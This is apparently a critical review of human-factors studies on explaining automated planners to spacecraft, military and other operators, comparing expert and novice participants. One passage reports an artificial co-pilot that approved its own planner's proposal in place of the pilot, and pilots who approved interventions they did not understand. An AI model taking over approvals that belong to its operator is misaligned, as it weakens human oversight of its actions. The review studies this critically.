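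Castano and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary and broadly favourable. All six participants used the same tools under the researchers' guidance, so there was no comparison group, and six people are too few for a statistical comparison. The researchers included the camera reset to see whether it changed participants' trust, but they do not report whether it did. The study is better evidence about which information participants looked for than about whether the tools improved their plans.

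### Mars Express, Rosetta and the first rover planner

Operators doubted planning software long before the Neptune study. The European Space Agency's Mars Express spacecraft cannot observe Mars while pointing at Earth to send data, so it has to store its observations first. Its memory consists of separate stores, and new data overwrite the oldest when a store is full. *User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues, 2004) describes MEXAR, a planner that decides when to send the contents of each store.

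The researchers found the intended users sceptical at first. Mission planners were used to numbers in spreadsheets, so MEXAR showed a familiar table beside a graphical timeline. Cortellessa and colleagues write that the timeline was instrumental in convincing the agency's staff that the software addressed exactly the problem they had. Early users of the drilling planner had also wanted to check its model first. Both accounts come from developers, but they concern quite different kinds of work.

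Such scepticism persists. Hülsmann and Förstner (2023), in *AI-Based Spacecraft Operations and the Issue of Lacking Trust*, surveyed space operations professionals in Germany and elsewhere in Europe because operators complained that they could not understand or trust AI systems. Their survey concerned machine learning, which usually gives operators less to inspect than a planner with written rules.

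MEXAR's formal usability test used two PhD students and two research programmers, all with experience of planning and scheduling software, because the researchers could not get access to mission planners during development. Three of the four first had training, in sessions of 60 and 30 minutes, and all four spent about an hour on the tasks while thinking aloud. The participants had *planner expertise*, knowledge of how such software behaves, but not the *domain expertise* that comes from running a mission.

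The participants understood the displays of the problem and its solutions, but MEXAR's descriptions of its algorithms were so poor that participants tended to pick an algorithm at random. If people who knew planning software could not make a reasoned choice, mission planners would probably have struggled too. Cortellessa and colleagues concluded that the software should describe the options in terms its users understand. They left explanations of overloaded transmission windows for future work.

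NASA's main earlier experience with rover planning software was MAPGEN, which helped operators plan for the two Mars Exploration Rovers that landed in 2004. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2005 account of it by Bresina and colleagues. Users could see how far an activity would move by dragging it along a timeline to its earliest or latest possible start, but MAPGEN did not give an explicit reason why the planner couldn't achieve what they wanted. This comparison comes from the developers of a later tool and isn't a record of what users asked for.

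Operators of the European Rosetta spacecraft had a related problem. Their software displayed each round of scheduling, but they had to work out for themselves in which earlier round a failed activity would still have fit. Crosscheck's second step automates that search. Its developers had some evidence that operators needed this answer, because people were already working it out by hand.

### Crews who schedule their own work

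On distant missions, astronauts may have to plan their own days because messages to Earth take too long. NASA's scheduling tool for this, Playbook, works like a shared calendar. Crew members drag activities along a timeline, and the software warns them of conflicts, such as two people needing the same treadmill. People build the schedules and Playbook checks them, so the Playbook studies concern help with planning rather than explanations of an automated planner's choices.

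*Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions* (Shelat, Homer and colleagues) cites laboratory experiments by Marquez and colleagues (2023) that tested how novice schedulers' performance depends on features of the schedule, such as the type of constraint. Novices may be reasonable participants for this question. Astronauts are experts in many things, but specialists on the ground have usually built the timelines, so a crew taking over the task would have much less practice than those specialists.

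Shelat and colleagues studied 32 "astronaut-like" people in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Crews of four spent 45 days on a simulated mission to Phobos, a moon of Mars. They followed their timelines in Playbook and rescheduled some of their own work. Each member also planned a whole day for the crew once or twice, depending on the campaign.

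Half of the crews had extra visual aids. Grey "No-Go" zones showed where an activity would break a constraint, and the software suggested ways to fix violations. The zones show much the same information as Crosscheck's valid intervals, but a person can use them without learning the term "valid interval". After the mission, each participant rated Playbook's usability.

| Rating | With aids | Without aids | p-value |
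| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall usability (0 to 100) | 88.4 | 81.6 | 0.09 |
| Efficiency (−3 to 3) | 2.28 | 1.78 | 0.03 |
| Dependability (−3 to 3) | 2.34 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| Ease of learning (−3 to 3) | 2.38 | 2.20 | 0.41 |

NASA's handbook gives 85 as a typical overall score for a usable system, and Playbook reached that score with the aids but not without them. The difference between the groups is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported spread, runs from about −1 to 15 points. The researchers also tested seven ratings without adjusting for the number of tests, and treated members of the same crew as independent. Crew members lived together for 45 days and probably influenced each other's opinions, so the comparison is closer to four crews against four than to 16 people against 16.

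The HERA data include opinions after weeks of use, which a crowdworker study can't provide. Participants rated the aids only at the end, so the ratings can't show whether the aids became more or less useful over time. The ratings also can't show whether the aids led to better schedules, since a person may like a warning and still choose a poor time.

### Explanations for diagnosing faults

Two recent studies tested explanations in simulated spaceflight, but neither provides evidence about how operators judge plans. The first concerns Daphne, an AI agent that helps diagnose faults on board. Dutta, Josan and colleagues argue in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (2022) that such an agent could be an astronaut's first source of help in an emergency, when a reply from Earth would arrive too late.

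*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised experiment in which each participant completed two sessions. Daphne described how likely each diagnosis was in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed explanations were particularly effective in those cases. The abstract doesn't identify the participants as astronauts or flight controllers, so the result can't be attributed to experts.

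Diagnosing a fault is also a different kind of judgement from accepting a plan. The fault has already happened, and in a simulation the researchers know its cause, whereas a plan concerns the future and several may be acceptable. The Daphne result is more relevant to the engineers in the Neptune study who examined returned data, because they also had to infer a cause from incomplete evidence.

In the second study, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator and measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Indexers describe the participants only as male and female adults and young adults, which doesn't show whether they had any experience of spacecraft operations.

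### What operators asked

The questions that came up in work with operators overlap only partly with those that researchers have tested in toy domains.

| Question | Where it came up | Closest test with lay participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why isn't this activity in the schedule, and what could change that? | Science planners' sessions with Crosscheck | Eifler and colleagues' conflicts between plan properties |
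| How likely is each outcome, including getting everything? | Neptune study | None; the grid-map explanations needed no probabilities |
| How close does the plan come to a limit? | Neptune study | None |
| What did the spacecraft do, if some data are missing? | Neptune study | Singh and colleagues' participants working out what had changed in a video game |
| Is the software solving the problem we actually have? | Introduction of MEXAR | None; researchers taught participants the model |

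The researchers observed these concerns directly, although their scenarios and tools prompted some of them. The reported Neptune findings do not include the main question from the rescue and robot navigation experiments, which was whether a plan is the best one available. Those experiments gave participants a fixed measure of a good plan, whereas the Neptune team had to negotiate one before it could say which plan was best.

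Expertise may have caused the difference, but the operators also had different problems and tools from the crowdworkers. A lay person who saw 10,000 simulated outcomes might also ask about the chance of getting everything. Answering these questions might improve operators' decisions, but none of the studies with operators compared decisions made with and without the answers.

The overlap between crowdworkers and operators is greatest for conflicts, where both groups have to decide what to give up, so crowdworker evidence is probably most relevant to operators here. A science planner can also try raising an activity's priority. A conflict in Copilot may depend on the order in which Copilot placed the activities, so a higher priority could get the activity into the schedule without anyone giving up an observation.

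## Studies with military operators and with students in their place

Unlike the spacecraft studies, several experiments in military scenarios have compared the decisions people made with more and less explanation of a plan. In the clearest of these comparisons, students played the operator. Most studies with serving pilots and soldiers varied something else, such as how much of the planning the software did. Treating the two groups of studies together as evidence about military operators makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

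### What each transparency level adds

Most of the explanation experiments use Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, a classification by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness means perceiving a situation, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The classification applies these three steps to a software agent such as a planner. A transparency level is how much of the agent's plan, reasoning and predictions an interface shows. The original version groups uncertainty with predictions, but some experiments add it as a separate step.

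Suppose a planner has to respond to a report of smoke at the edge of a military base:

| Level | What the operator might see |
| --- | --- |
| Plan | Drone 2 and a ground robot will go to the north gate |
| Reasoning | The planner put speed ahead of fuel, and these two can get there first |
| Predicted outcome | They will arrive in six minutes and can watch the whole gate |
| Uncertainty | The wind data are an hour old, so the drone may need nine minutes |

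The first row contains only the plan. The second explains it, and the other two help the operator judge whether it is good enough. An operator who knows that the wind has changed could use the last row to find the plan's weak point.

Experimenters usually add the levels cumulatively. If people do better with three levels than with one, the predictions may have helped, or the reasoning alone may have been enough. Each added level also fills more of the screen, so the measured effect combines the benefit of more information with the burden of reading it.

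### Students choosing between two plans

The task in the best-known of these experiments came from a US military project called IMPACT. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe the project's prototype control station in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*. From this station, one person manages a dozen simulated vehicles that defend a base. The person gives a high-level command, known as a "play", and the software allocates vehicles, plans their routes and recommends what to do.

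In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants choose between an agent's first-choice and second-choice plans for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

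As the transparency level rose, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and rated it as more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase, whereas in earlier research greater transparency had improved performance but also increased both.

The abstract says that participants "played the role" of a vehicle operator and mentions no military experience. The result therefore can't count as evidence from operators, even though the paper recommends it to designers of military systems.

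In one respect, the task is closer to an operator's work than most toy problems are. The agent failed because it did not account for something the participant could know, and catching such failures is a large part of an operator's job. But in the search-and-rescue and package-delivery studies, the planner was always right and the person had outdated information.

The task is also easier than an operator's work because a second plan was always on the screen. Crowdworkers in the robot navigation study did badly without explanations largely because they had to find a better route themselves, whereas participants in the two-plan task only had to notice that the plan next to the recommended one might be better. Always accepting the first choice would score 62.5%, so only scores well above that are evidence of careful judgement.

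The increase in trust is hard to interpret. An agent that is wrong on three missions in eight does not deserve much more trust just because it shows its reasoning. Transparency would have improved participants' judgement if they trusted the agent more on the missions where it was right and less on the others, but an overall trust rating can't show whether they did this or just trusted it more in general.

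The participants in a later experiment with the same error rate were clearly students. The 53 university students had an average age of 21.7 and received about an hour of training. They again made more correct choices when the agent was more transparent, and they did not report a higher workload. An hour of training is longer than is usual in online studies and would cover the controls and symbols, but it would not give a student much sense of when a commander's intent should override a faster route.

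The improvement did not appear again in the next study, of 29 students, where performance did not differ between conditions. This is only weak evidence against the earlier result, because a sample of 29 can reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, even if every participant tries every condition. With 53 participants, the minimum is about 0.4 standard deviations. The benefit for students may be real but modest, or it may depend on details of the display that changed between experiments.

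Showing uncertainty has had less consistent effects than showing reasons. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two experiments in which trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once uncertainty was added. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, report that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust.

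Lower trust isn't necessarily a drawback here, since a person who learns that an estimate is unreliable should rely on it less. Usability is more of a concern, because an operator who finds the display awkward may stop consulting it.

### An Army route planner tested on laboratory staff

The US Army Research Laboratory took the idea further in two displays for soldiers who will direct robotic combat vehicles. The first was a route planner. With the standard interface, a crew member clicks on a destination and sees a line from the vehicle to that point. The line does not show how the vehicle will get around buildings or whether it will squeeze through alleys. The new planner computes a complete route and draws it on the map.

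Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, tested this on ten volunteers from the laboratory's civilian workforce. In 25 trials, participants alternately saw the standard line and the full route, and then drew the route they expected the vehicle to take. The researchers measured error as the area between the drawn route and the real one, in map squares three metres wide. It averaged 6,866 squares with the standard interface and 1,195 with the new one, a fall of 83%.

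The new planner showed the full route the vehicle would take, so participants who used it only had to copy that route. Perelman and colleagues say that the remaining error reflects the drawing task. The experiment shows that people can't guess a winding route from a straight line. It provides no evidence that participants understood why the vehicle would go that way, or that they would have noticed a bad route.

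The researchers also describe the result as a 319% improvement over the standard interface. That figure does not follow from the averages, and an error can't fall by more than 100%, so it must come from some other calculation. The programme's target was at least 25% better understanding, which the route planner would have met by almost any measure.

The second display, called the Comparator, comes closer to an explanation. It scores a route on criteria such as ease of movement, exposure to signal jamming and avoidance of possible roadside bombs. The vehicle's planner keeps a separate cost map for each type of threat, with higher costs near known threats. It adds the relevant maps together, then searches for the route with the lowest total cost. The Comparator adds up the finished route's cost on each map separately, so a crew member can see which criteria the route does worse on.

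To test the Comparator, the researchers showed participants a single route on a map with the threats marked and asked which of four criteria the planner had used: movement, jamming, bombs or all threats together. Participants answered 44 such questions without the Comparator, then the same 44 with it. Nine of the ten improved, and the average improvement was about 16%, short of the 25% target.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice, since the Comparator always came second and the questions were the same. The display also gave strong clues to the answer. If a route scored well on avoiding bombs and poorly on everything else, participants didn't need to reason much about the map. A crew member using the finished tool would choose the criteria before planning a route, so participants had to work out something that the user would often already know.

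Participants did find a fault that would probably have troubled soldiers too. They said the display's scale, which used the shortest route as its baseline, was hard to understand, and the researchers later changed it. Lay testers are useful for finding this sort of problem because it doesn't depend on military training.

The test did not show whether the Comparator would help soldiers choose a route, because the civilian staff never had to choose one. Perelman and colleagues cite a 2012 study which found that infantry company commanders mostly plan by rules of thumb and can assess the same situation very differently. Two commanders might therefore look at the same scores and pick different routes, both for defensible reasons. The test did not cover this kind of disagreement, which is the reason such a display is worth building.

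### German helicopter pilots and their planning software

Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, have tested planning software with military pilots for several years. In the test missions, several drones scout ahead of a crewed transport helicopter. The helicopter's commander plans the mission and directs the drones while the other pilot flies. The cockpit simulator models flight and the battlefield in detail, so the pilots can apply what they know.

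The programme's software includes a *mixed-initiative planner*, which lets either the pilot or the software propose changes to the plan. In a test with German military helicopter pilots, the planner offered three levels of automation and was most useful when time was short and workload was high. The test varied how much the planner helped and did not compare explanations.

Schmitt, Roth and colleagues (2018) then varied the explanation in *Experimental Validation Of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*. They added information to the planner, based on the transparency levels, to help people perceive its proposals, understand them and anticipate their effects. Participants' situation awareness and performance improved, but their reported trust in the planner did not measurably change.

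A companion experiment tested a different agent, a kind of artificial co-pilot that steps in when the crew is overloaded. In *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues (2018) had it communicate more like a human colleague so that the crew could follow what it was doing. Situation awareness improved again, and participants saw the agent as more intelligent and more like a person. Seeming more intelligent has a drawback as well as a benefit, because it doesn't make a system more likely to be right.

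These two experiments would matter more for plan explanations than any others in the Munich programme, but their abstracts don't say who took part or how many. Pilots are a plausible guess, because one title refers to them and the group has recruited military pilots for other studies. Until those details are clear, the two results show only that transparency improved situation awareness in a realistic military simulation.

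The participants in two later studies were certainly military pilots, but neither study varied the explanation. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, recruited ten helicopter pilots with an average age of 42 and nearly 2,500 flight hours each. In each of six 10- to 15-minute missions, the pilot managed three drones and received requests to lend one to troops on the ground. The pilot had to fit each request into the mission plan.

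On two missions, pilots did this by hand. On another two, the software showed every workable solution and the consequences of each, such as the delay to other tasks, but did not rank the solutions. On the remaining two, it proposed the solution it rated best, which the pilot could accept or modify. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions. They also froze each mission without warning, gave the pilot an empty map and asked where the drones were. Pilots marked each position and drew an area around it to show how unsure they were.

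| | By hand | All solutions shown | Best solution proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated workload (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Response time (by hand = 100) | 100 | 71 | 66 |
| Error in drone positions (by hand = 100) | 100 | 97 | 125 |
| Area of uncertainty drawn (by hand = 100) | 100 | 79 | 130 |

Pilots given a single proposal responded fastest and found the work easiest, but they had the poorest idea of where their drones were. They seem to have been aware of this, since they drew the largest areas of uncertainty. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a solution and the reasons for it because they worked through the decision, so they remember less when a ready-made proposal removes that work.

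Roth and Schulte first call the results not significant, then call the differences in position error and response time significant. With ten pilots and widely varying scores, the first description seems safer. Some of the time saved may also have come from the screen layout, because the buttons needed for planning by hand were far apart.

The result in the middle column is tentative but relevant to explanations, because pilots who saw all the solutions had to compare them, much as crowdworkers compared alternative routes in the robot navigation study. These pilots responded almost as quickly as with a single proposal and remembered the drones' positions as well as when they planned by hand, but they reported the highest workload. An explanation that presents alternatives might therefore keep an operator better informed than one that only justifies the recommendation, but require more effort.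 The experiment could not test this because it had no condition in which the software proposed one solution and explained it. The researchers also did not measure whether the pilots chose good solutions.

Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, returned to the artificial co-pilot. It compares what the crew is doing with what the plan requires, and estimates how much attention each task demands. It then follows a rule of restraint:

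1. If the crew has overlooked an important task but could handle it, draw their attention to it.
2. If the task would overload them, make it simpler, for example by having the planner propose a solution.
3. If they can't handle it and the risk is high, do it for them.

In one mission, a commander who was busy with one drone forgot to send another to scout the next part of the route. The software had the planner propose the missing task, then accepted the proposal itself because there was little time. The pilot rated this very helpful. The case is relevant to oversight because the software gave the approval that an operator would normally give.

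The researchers examined 45 interventions with the crews. Pilots judged the type of intervention appropriate in 93% of cases but said they had clearly understood it in only 78%. If they answered both questions for all 45, these percentages correspond to 42 and 35 interventions, so in at least seven cases pilots approved of the software's intervention without clearly understanding it.

Explanations are meant to prevent approval without understanding, which occurred here among trained pilots in a realistic cockpit. Brand and Schulte name transparency as the main thing to improve, for example by announcing in advance which tasks the software will take over. Their study can't show whether that would help, because every crew used the same version of the software. They chose this design because experts are scarce and no two crews in complex missions meet exactly the same situation. They therefore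 made no hypotheses and described what happened. They do not report how many pilots took part.

### People in charge of several vehicles

An evaluation of the IMPACT control station itself had only eight participants. Each completed four hour-long trials, using twelve unmanned vehicles to respond to incoming tasks on a base. In each trial, they used either the new interface or a simpler one. They preferred the new interface and performed better with it across simple and complex missions combined.

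Experts in base defence and operators of unmanned vehicles had contributed to the design through interviews and analyses of their work. The eight people who tested it may not have been operators themselves, and unless their background is known, the evaluation is a poor basis for claims about military expertise. The two interfaces also differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any feature that explained a plan. Better performance might have come from clearer symbols or quicker commands.

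The participants' ability to manage a dozen vehicles contrasts with the results for six operators of the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. McGuire and Monarrez (2021) studied these operators at the US Naval Postgraduate School for Naval Special Warfare Command in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*. Each operator handled four simulated aircraft that developed engine failures, uncontrolled climbs or other emergencies, sometimes at the same time.

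Five of the six operators violated airspace restrictions when they managed more than one aircraft. Operators also missed faults, misdiagnosed others and had a collision. They reported tunnel vision while dealing with an emergency, and their pupils widened as the number of aircraft increased, a sign of mental effort. The researchers concluded that ScanEagle operators were not yet ready to control several aircraft each.

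Six people are too few to estimate how common such violations would be, since the 95% confidence interval for five out of six is about 36% to almost 100%. The scenarios were also intended to be severe. But the study shows how limited an operator's attention may be when an explanation appears. Someone who has failed to notice an engine fault is unlikely to read a paragraph about why the planner prefers one recovery route to another.

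The study did not test explanations, and no planner proposed a solution to the operators, so it doesn't contradict the IMPACT result. People may well manage twelve vehicles when they issue high-level commands to capable software, even though they struggle with two aircraft when they have to fly each one through an emergency. This difference in tasks is large enough to explain the difference in performance without considering who took part.

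In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues had soldiers and civilians do the same task at the US Military Academy at West Point. The 22 participants were six cadets, eight Army personnel of higher rank and eight civilians, two of whom had served in the Army. Each participant directed four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines to radio for permission to continue.

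With one interface, participants placed a separate waypoint for every robot. With the other, they placed one for the whole team and the software kept the formation, so the formations were perfect. Participants using the second interface also answered more questions about the situation correctly while they worked (93% against 88%, p = 0.02), but they took about as long and reported a similar mental load.

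"Transparent" in the title refers to plans that both people and robots can interpret, not to explanations of a machine's choices. The researchers supplied the plan as a sketch with standard military symbols, and participants carried it out. An officer judging a course of action generated by software instead has to find what is wrong with the plan.

The study was nevertheless unusual in having soldiers, cadets and civilians use the same interfaces in the same mission. Separate averages could have shown whether military experience affected the benefit, but Aldridge and colleagues report results only for the whole group. With six to eight people in each category, separate averages would have been rough, though still more informative than a comparison between different studies. The task, moving in a straight line over flat ground, may also have been too simple for experience to matter.

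### Army aviators with four tasks at once

The strongest transparency experiment on confirmed serving personnel gave the opposite result to the student studies. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested 24 qualified Army aviators with an average age of 39 and about 2,600 flight hours each.

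The aviators worked on a computer program that imitates the demands of a cockpit with four simultaneous tasks. They had to press a button when a light came on, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pump fuel between tanks. An automated system could take over some of this work. It used a model of how much each combination of tasks would strain a person to predict the strain five seconds ahead. If the predicted strain was too high, it picked the task whose removal would help most.

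The researchers varied the display and the type of handoff, and every aviator tried all four combinations. The *transparent* display showed the state of the automation and its reasons, while the *opaque* one showed much less. Handoffs were either *voluntary*, where the system suggested that the aviator hand over a task, or *forced*, where the system took the task.

The researchers had predicted that transparency would reduce workload and improve both awareness and trust. None of the three predictions held:

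- Workload was higher with the transparent display (p = 0.002), and aviators monitored the lights and juggled the tasks less efficiently.
- Aviators understood the situation and anticipated events better with the *opaque* display (p = 0.005).
- Transparency did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.098).

Aviators kept a much better understanding of the situation when they decided on the handoff themselves (p < 0.001), and they relied on the automation more appropriately. The researchers had hoped transparency would have these effects. Overall, the opaque display with voluntary handoffs worked best, and the transparent display with forced handoffs worked worst. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays as the default for demanding flights, with explanations available on request or at selected moments.

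The comparison is well controlled for an expert study, because each aviator served as their own control and finished all the sessions. But the aviators had no plan to approve. The transparent display explained why the system proposed to take over, for example, the fuel pumps, and an aviator who ignored the reason lost little. For someone deciding whether to accept a route past an enemy position, the reason is often the most important information on the screen.

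The task also made little use of the aviators' expertise. Pressing buttons when lights come on requires vigilance and coordination, which pilots have practised, but no knowledge of weather, terrain or tactics. Their cockpit experience may have helped them divide their attention, but it could not have helped them judge whether the automation's reasons were good.

### How far the results agree

Arranging the results by outcome makes the pattern clearer. The left column combines students with participants the papers do not clearly identify.

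| Effect of more transparency | Students and unidentified participants | Army aviators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload | No increase (Mercado and colleagues; experiment with 53 students) | Higher |
| Trust | Higher (Mercado and colleagues); no measurable change (Schmitt and colleagues) | No significant increase |
| Situation awareness | Better (Schmitt and colleagues; Brand and colleagues) | Worse understanding and anticipation |
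| Choosing the right plan | Better in two experiments with two plans; no difference in the study that recruited 29 students | Not tested |

The studies' results differ most clearly on workload, but expertise is probably not the main reason. The students could attend to one decision at a time, so reading another line of text took them a few seconds at most. The aviators had to take their eyes off three or four other tasks to read it. Students given the same tasks might have found the transparent display just as tiring. Mercado and colleagues note that earlier research had found higher workload with more transparency, so the increase is not limited to serving aviators.

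The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues suggests the same. Their novices decided faster when they saw how the vehicle recommendations had been calculated, but their task consisted mainly of choosing vehicles. In the Munich simulator, scouting and flying compete for attention, and the co-pilot is designed to stay silent unless the crew needs it. How busy people are seems to predict the burden of an explanation better than their occupation does.

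The disagreement about situation awareness is harder to settle. Transparency improved awareness in the Munich experiments, which were closer to real missions than the aviators' four tasks. Expertise could explain the difference if the Munich participants were students, a detail that any study should report at the start of its methods section. If they were pilots, two groups of professionals got opposite results, and the difference would have to come from the display or the mission.

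There is weak evidence that the groups differ in trust. Trust rose among Mercado and colleagues' participants but not measurably in the Munich planner experiment or among the aviators. Experienced people may base their trust more on how well a system performs than on how much it discloses. Small samples could explain the difference equally well, because a modest rise in trust could easily go undetected among 24 people.

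Students may differ most from operators in how they respond to information about uncertainty. In the military scenarios, showing uncertainty did not increase participants' trust and may have made the display less usable. Gig drivers trusted an earnings tool more when it gave a range, and a scientist in the Neptune study complained that the odds came too late. People who have seen forecasts fail may expect a range and distrust a single figure, while a student who has just learned the task may take a range as a sign that the software is unreliable. This is only a hypothesis, because the drivers and scientists were doing quite different work from the students.

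These studies offer no like-for-like comparison of operators and students on the most important judgement, whether to accept a planner's recommendation. The students chose between plans with different amounts of explanation, the German pilots chose between solutions without any change in explanation, and the Army aviators had different explanations but no plan. Serving operators could do the two-plan task without any change to the software. They might gain less from the agent's reasoning than students did, because they could spot a conflict with the commander's intent without it, or they might gain more, because they would know which of the agent's reasons to question.

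## Other professionals, and direct comparisons of novices and experts

A few experiments have given novices and experts the same system, unlike the studies of students and Army aviators. The one closest to planning used the computer game Minecraft, and its experts were students who built quickly.

### A robot teammate for fast and slow builders

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people worked with a software teammate, or "cobot", to build a four-level house that needed 89 objects. The cobot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The two shared materials through a chest, and the person could not send the cobot messages.

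The cobot followed a policy instead of working out a whole plan in advance. The policy consisted of two decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions. One tree guessed what the person was doing, and the other used that guess to choose the cobot's next action. Each tree reached an answer after two questions. The researchers compared three displays, all of which included the cobot's own view of the game:

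- no explanation;
- a short phrase giving the current answer from each tree;
- the trees in full, with the active branches highlighted.

The first study tested what 48 participants learned from these displays. They watched about ten minutes of play with each one, and every two minutes the screen went blank and they answered multiple-choice questions. Participants were equally aware of what was happening with all three displays. Both explanations helped them understand how the cobot made its decisions, but only the full trees helped them predict what it would do next.

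In the second study, 30 people aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, had to build the house as fast as possible. Each built it alone, then three times with the cobot, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they would meet three different cobots, although the same program controlled all three. Half saw explanations of both trees, while the other half saw only how the cobot chose its actions, without its guess about what they were doing.

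The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The two groups responded differently to the explanations:

| | Slower builders | Faster builders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation compared with none | Faster with the short phrase; no benefit from the full trees | Slower with explanations, taking both types together |
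| Explaining both trees instead of one | No significant difference | Slower |

The researchers suggest that the experts could already predict a cooperative teammate, so reading the explanations took them more time than it saved. This is plausible, because if both groups looked at the screen for about as long, the difference must come from what they gained by looking. The result also adds to the finding that Army aviators did worse with a transparent display while handling four tasks at once. In Minecraft both groups had the same task, so the task alone can't explain why only one of them benefited.

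The evidence that explanations slowed the experts down is weaker than the reported p < 0.05 suggests. The test has 33 degrees of freedom, so it probably used 34 measurements, two for each expert. Both measurements would compare a session with an explanation to the expert's single session without one, so if that session were unusually quick, both explanations would appear to slow the expert down. Accounting for a correlation of 0.5 between the two measurements would raise the p-value from about 0.04 to about 0.11. The paper's main text also tests the two groups separately, which is less convincing than testing whether the effect differed between them.

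The researchers divided the students into experts and novices after seeing the data, but they based the division on a task that came before any explanation, so the explanations could not have influenced who counted as an expert. The label "expert" means only that a student was quick at a game, and does not imply years of practice or responsibility for the result.

The experiment also did not test oversight. Participants never had to approve the cobot's decisions, and the researchers used a 30-person pilot study to make the cobot highly cooperative. An expert who ignored the explanations therefore lost little. If the cobot had sometimes wasted materials, that expert might have gained from reading them.

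Participants in general rated the cobot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it showed its decision trees than when it gave no explanations, even though the trees had not made either group faster. As in the crowdworkers' Mars rover problem, high ratings were a poor guide to performance. Participants in the first study, who only had to watch, had also answered comprehension questions best with the full trees, but understanding a teammate better evidently doesn't help much if a person has to stop working to do it.

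### Trivia experts and novices

An experiment with Quizbowl, a trivia game popular with students, also found that experts and novices benefited from different explanations, although it did not involve planning. Players see a question one word at a time, and the clues become easier as it goes on. A player can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining 10 points for a right answer or losing 5 for a wrong one.

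Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave players a computer teammate that updated its guesses every four words. It could show three kinds of help, which the researchers switched on and off at random from question to question:

- its ten best guesses, with a score for each;
- *evidence*, passages from its training data that supported its top guess;
- *highlights*, which marked the words in the question that had led to that guess.

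The experts were Quizbowl enthusiasts from an online forum, and the novices came from Mechanical Turk. The researchers excluded people who had answered very few questions, which left 30 players in each group. The experts answered 1,983 questions and the novices 600.

Highlights improved the experts' accuracy most, while the novices benefited most from evidence. Only the experts gained extra from seeing both together. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that the novices may have had too much to read. The experts probably also knew when they could safely look away from the question.

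The explanations affected the experts less overall, perhaps because they were more confident in their own answers. Novices relied on the computer more. They waited much longer than the experts to answer when they had no help, but with help they answered at about the same point in the question and were wrong more often than the experts. The researchers conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and that experts were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

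Incentives could explain part of this. Experts played against each other, so they could lose the question by waiting. Novices played alone and had to answer at least 20 questions and finish with a positive total score. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 5 for a wrong one, so they needed to be right only slightly more than a third of the time. A novice who wanted to finish quickly could answer as soon as the computer showed a reasonable guess, without trusting it much.

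The comparison also mixes the benefit of an explanation with the benefit of seeing an answer. When the researchers switched off all three kinds of help, players had no information from the computer. In the paper's example, the heading of the evidence panel names the computer's top guess, so a novice who did well with evidence may have just copied that name.

The experts' own judgement did not always help them. The computer guessed correctly on a question about a book by Copernicus, but its evidence included a confusing statement that the book's preface was "not actually by him", and three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers. On another question, three experts who saw a passage about Thoreau's refusal to pay a poll tax identified his essay before half of the question had appeared, while the earliest correct answer without the passage came after 72% of the question had appeared.

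The best explanation format differed between the two groups, so a company that chose a format by testing on crowdworkers might give its operators the less helpful one. A single trivia game can't show how often this would happen with plans.

### Airline pilots and an early suggestion

Airline pilots took part in one of the earliest and most informative experiments on how professionals judge a planner's proposals. The experiment compared three versions of the same tool in a realistic task, but it had no novice group. Each pilot had to choose a complete route, so the experiment dealt with whole plans.

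Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) recruited 30 pilots from eight major airlines for *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. Each session lasted three hours, about half of which was training with the flight-planning tool.

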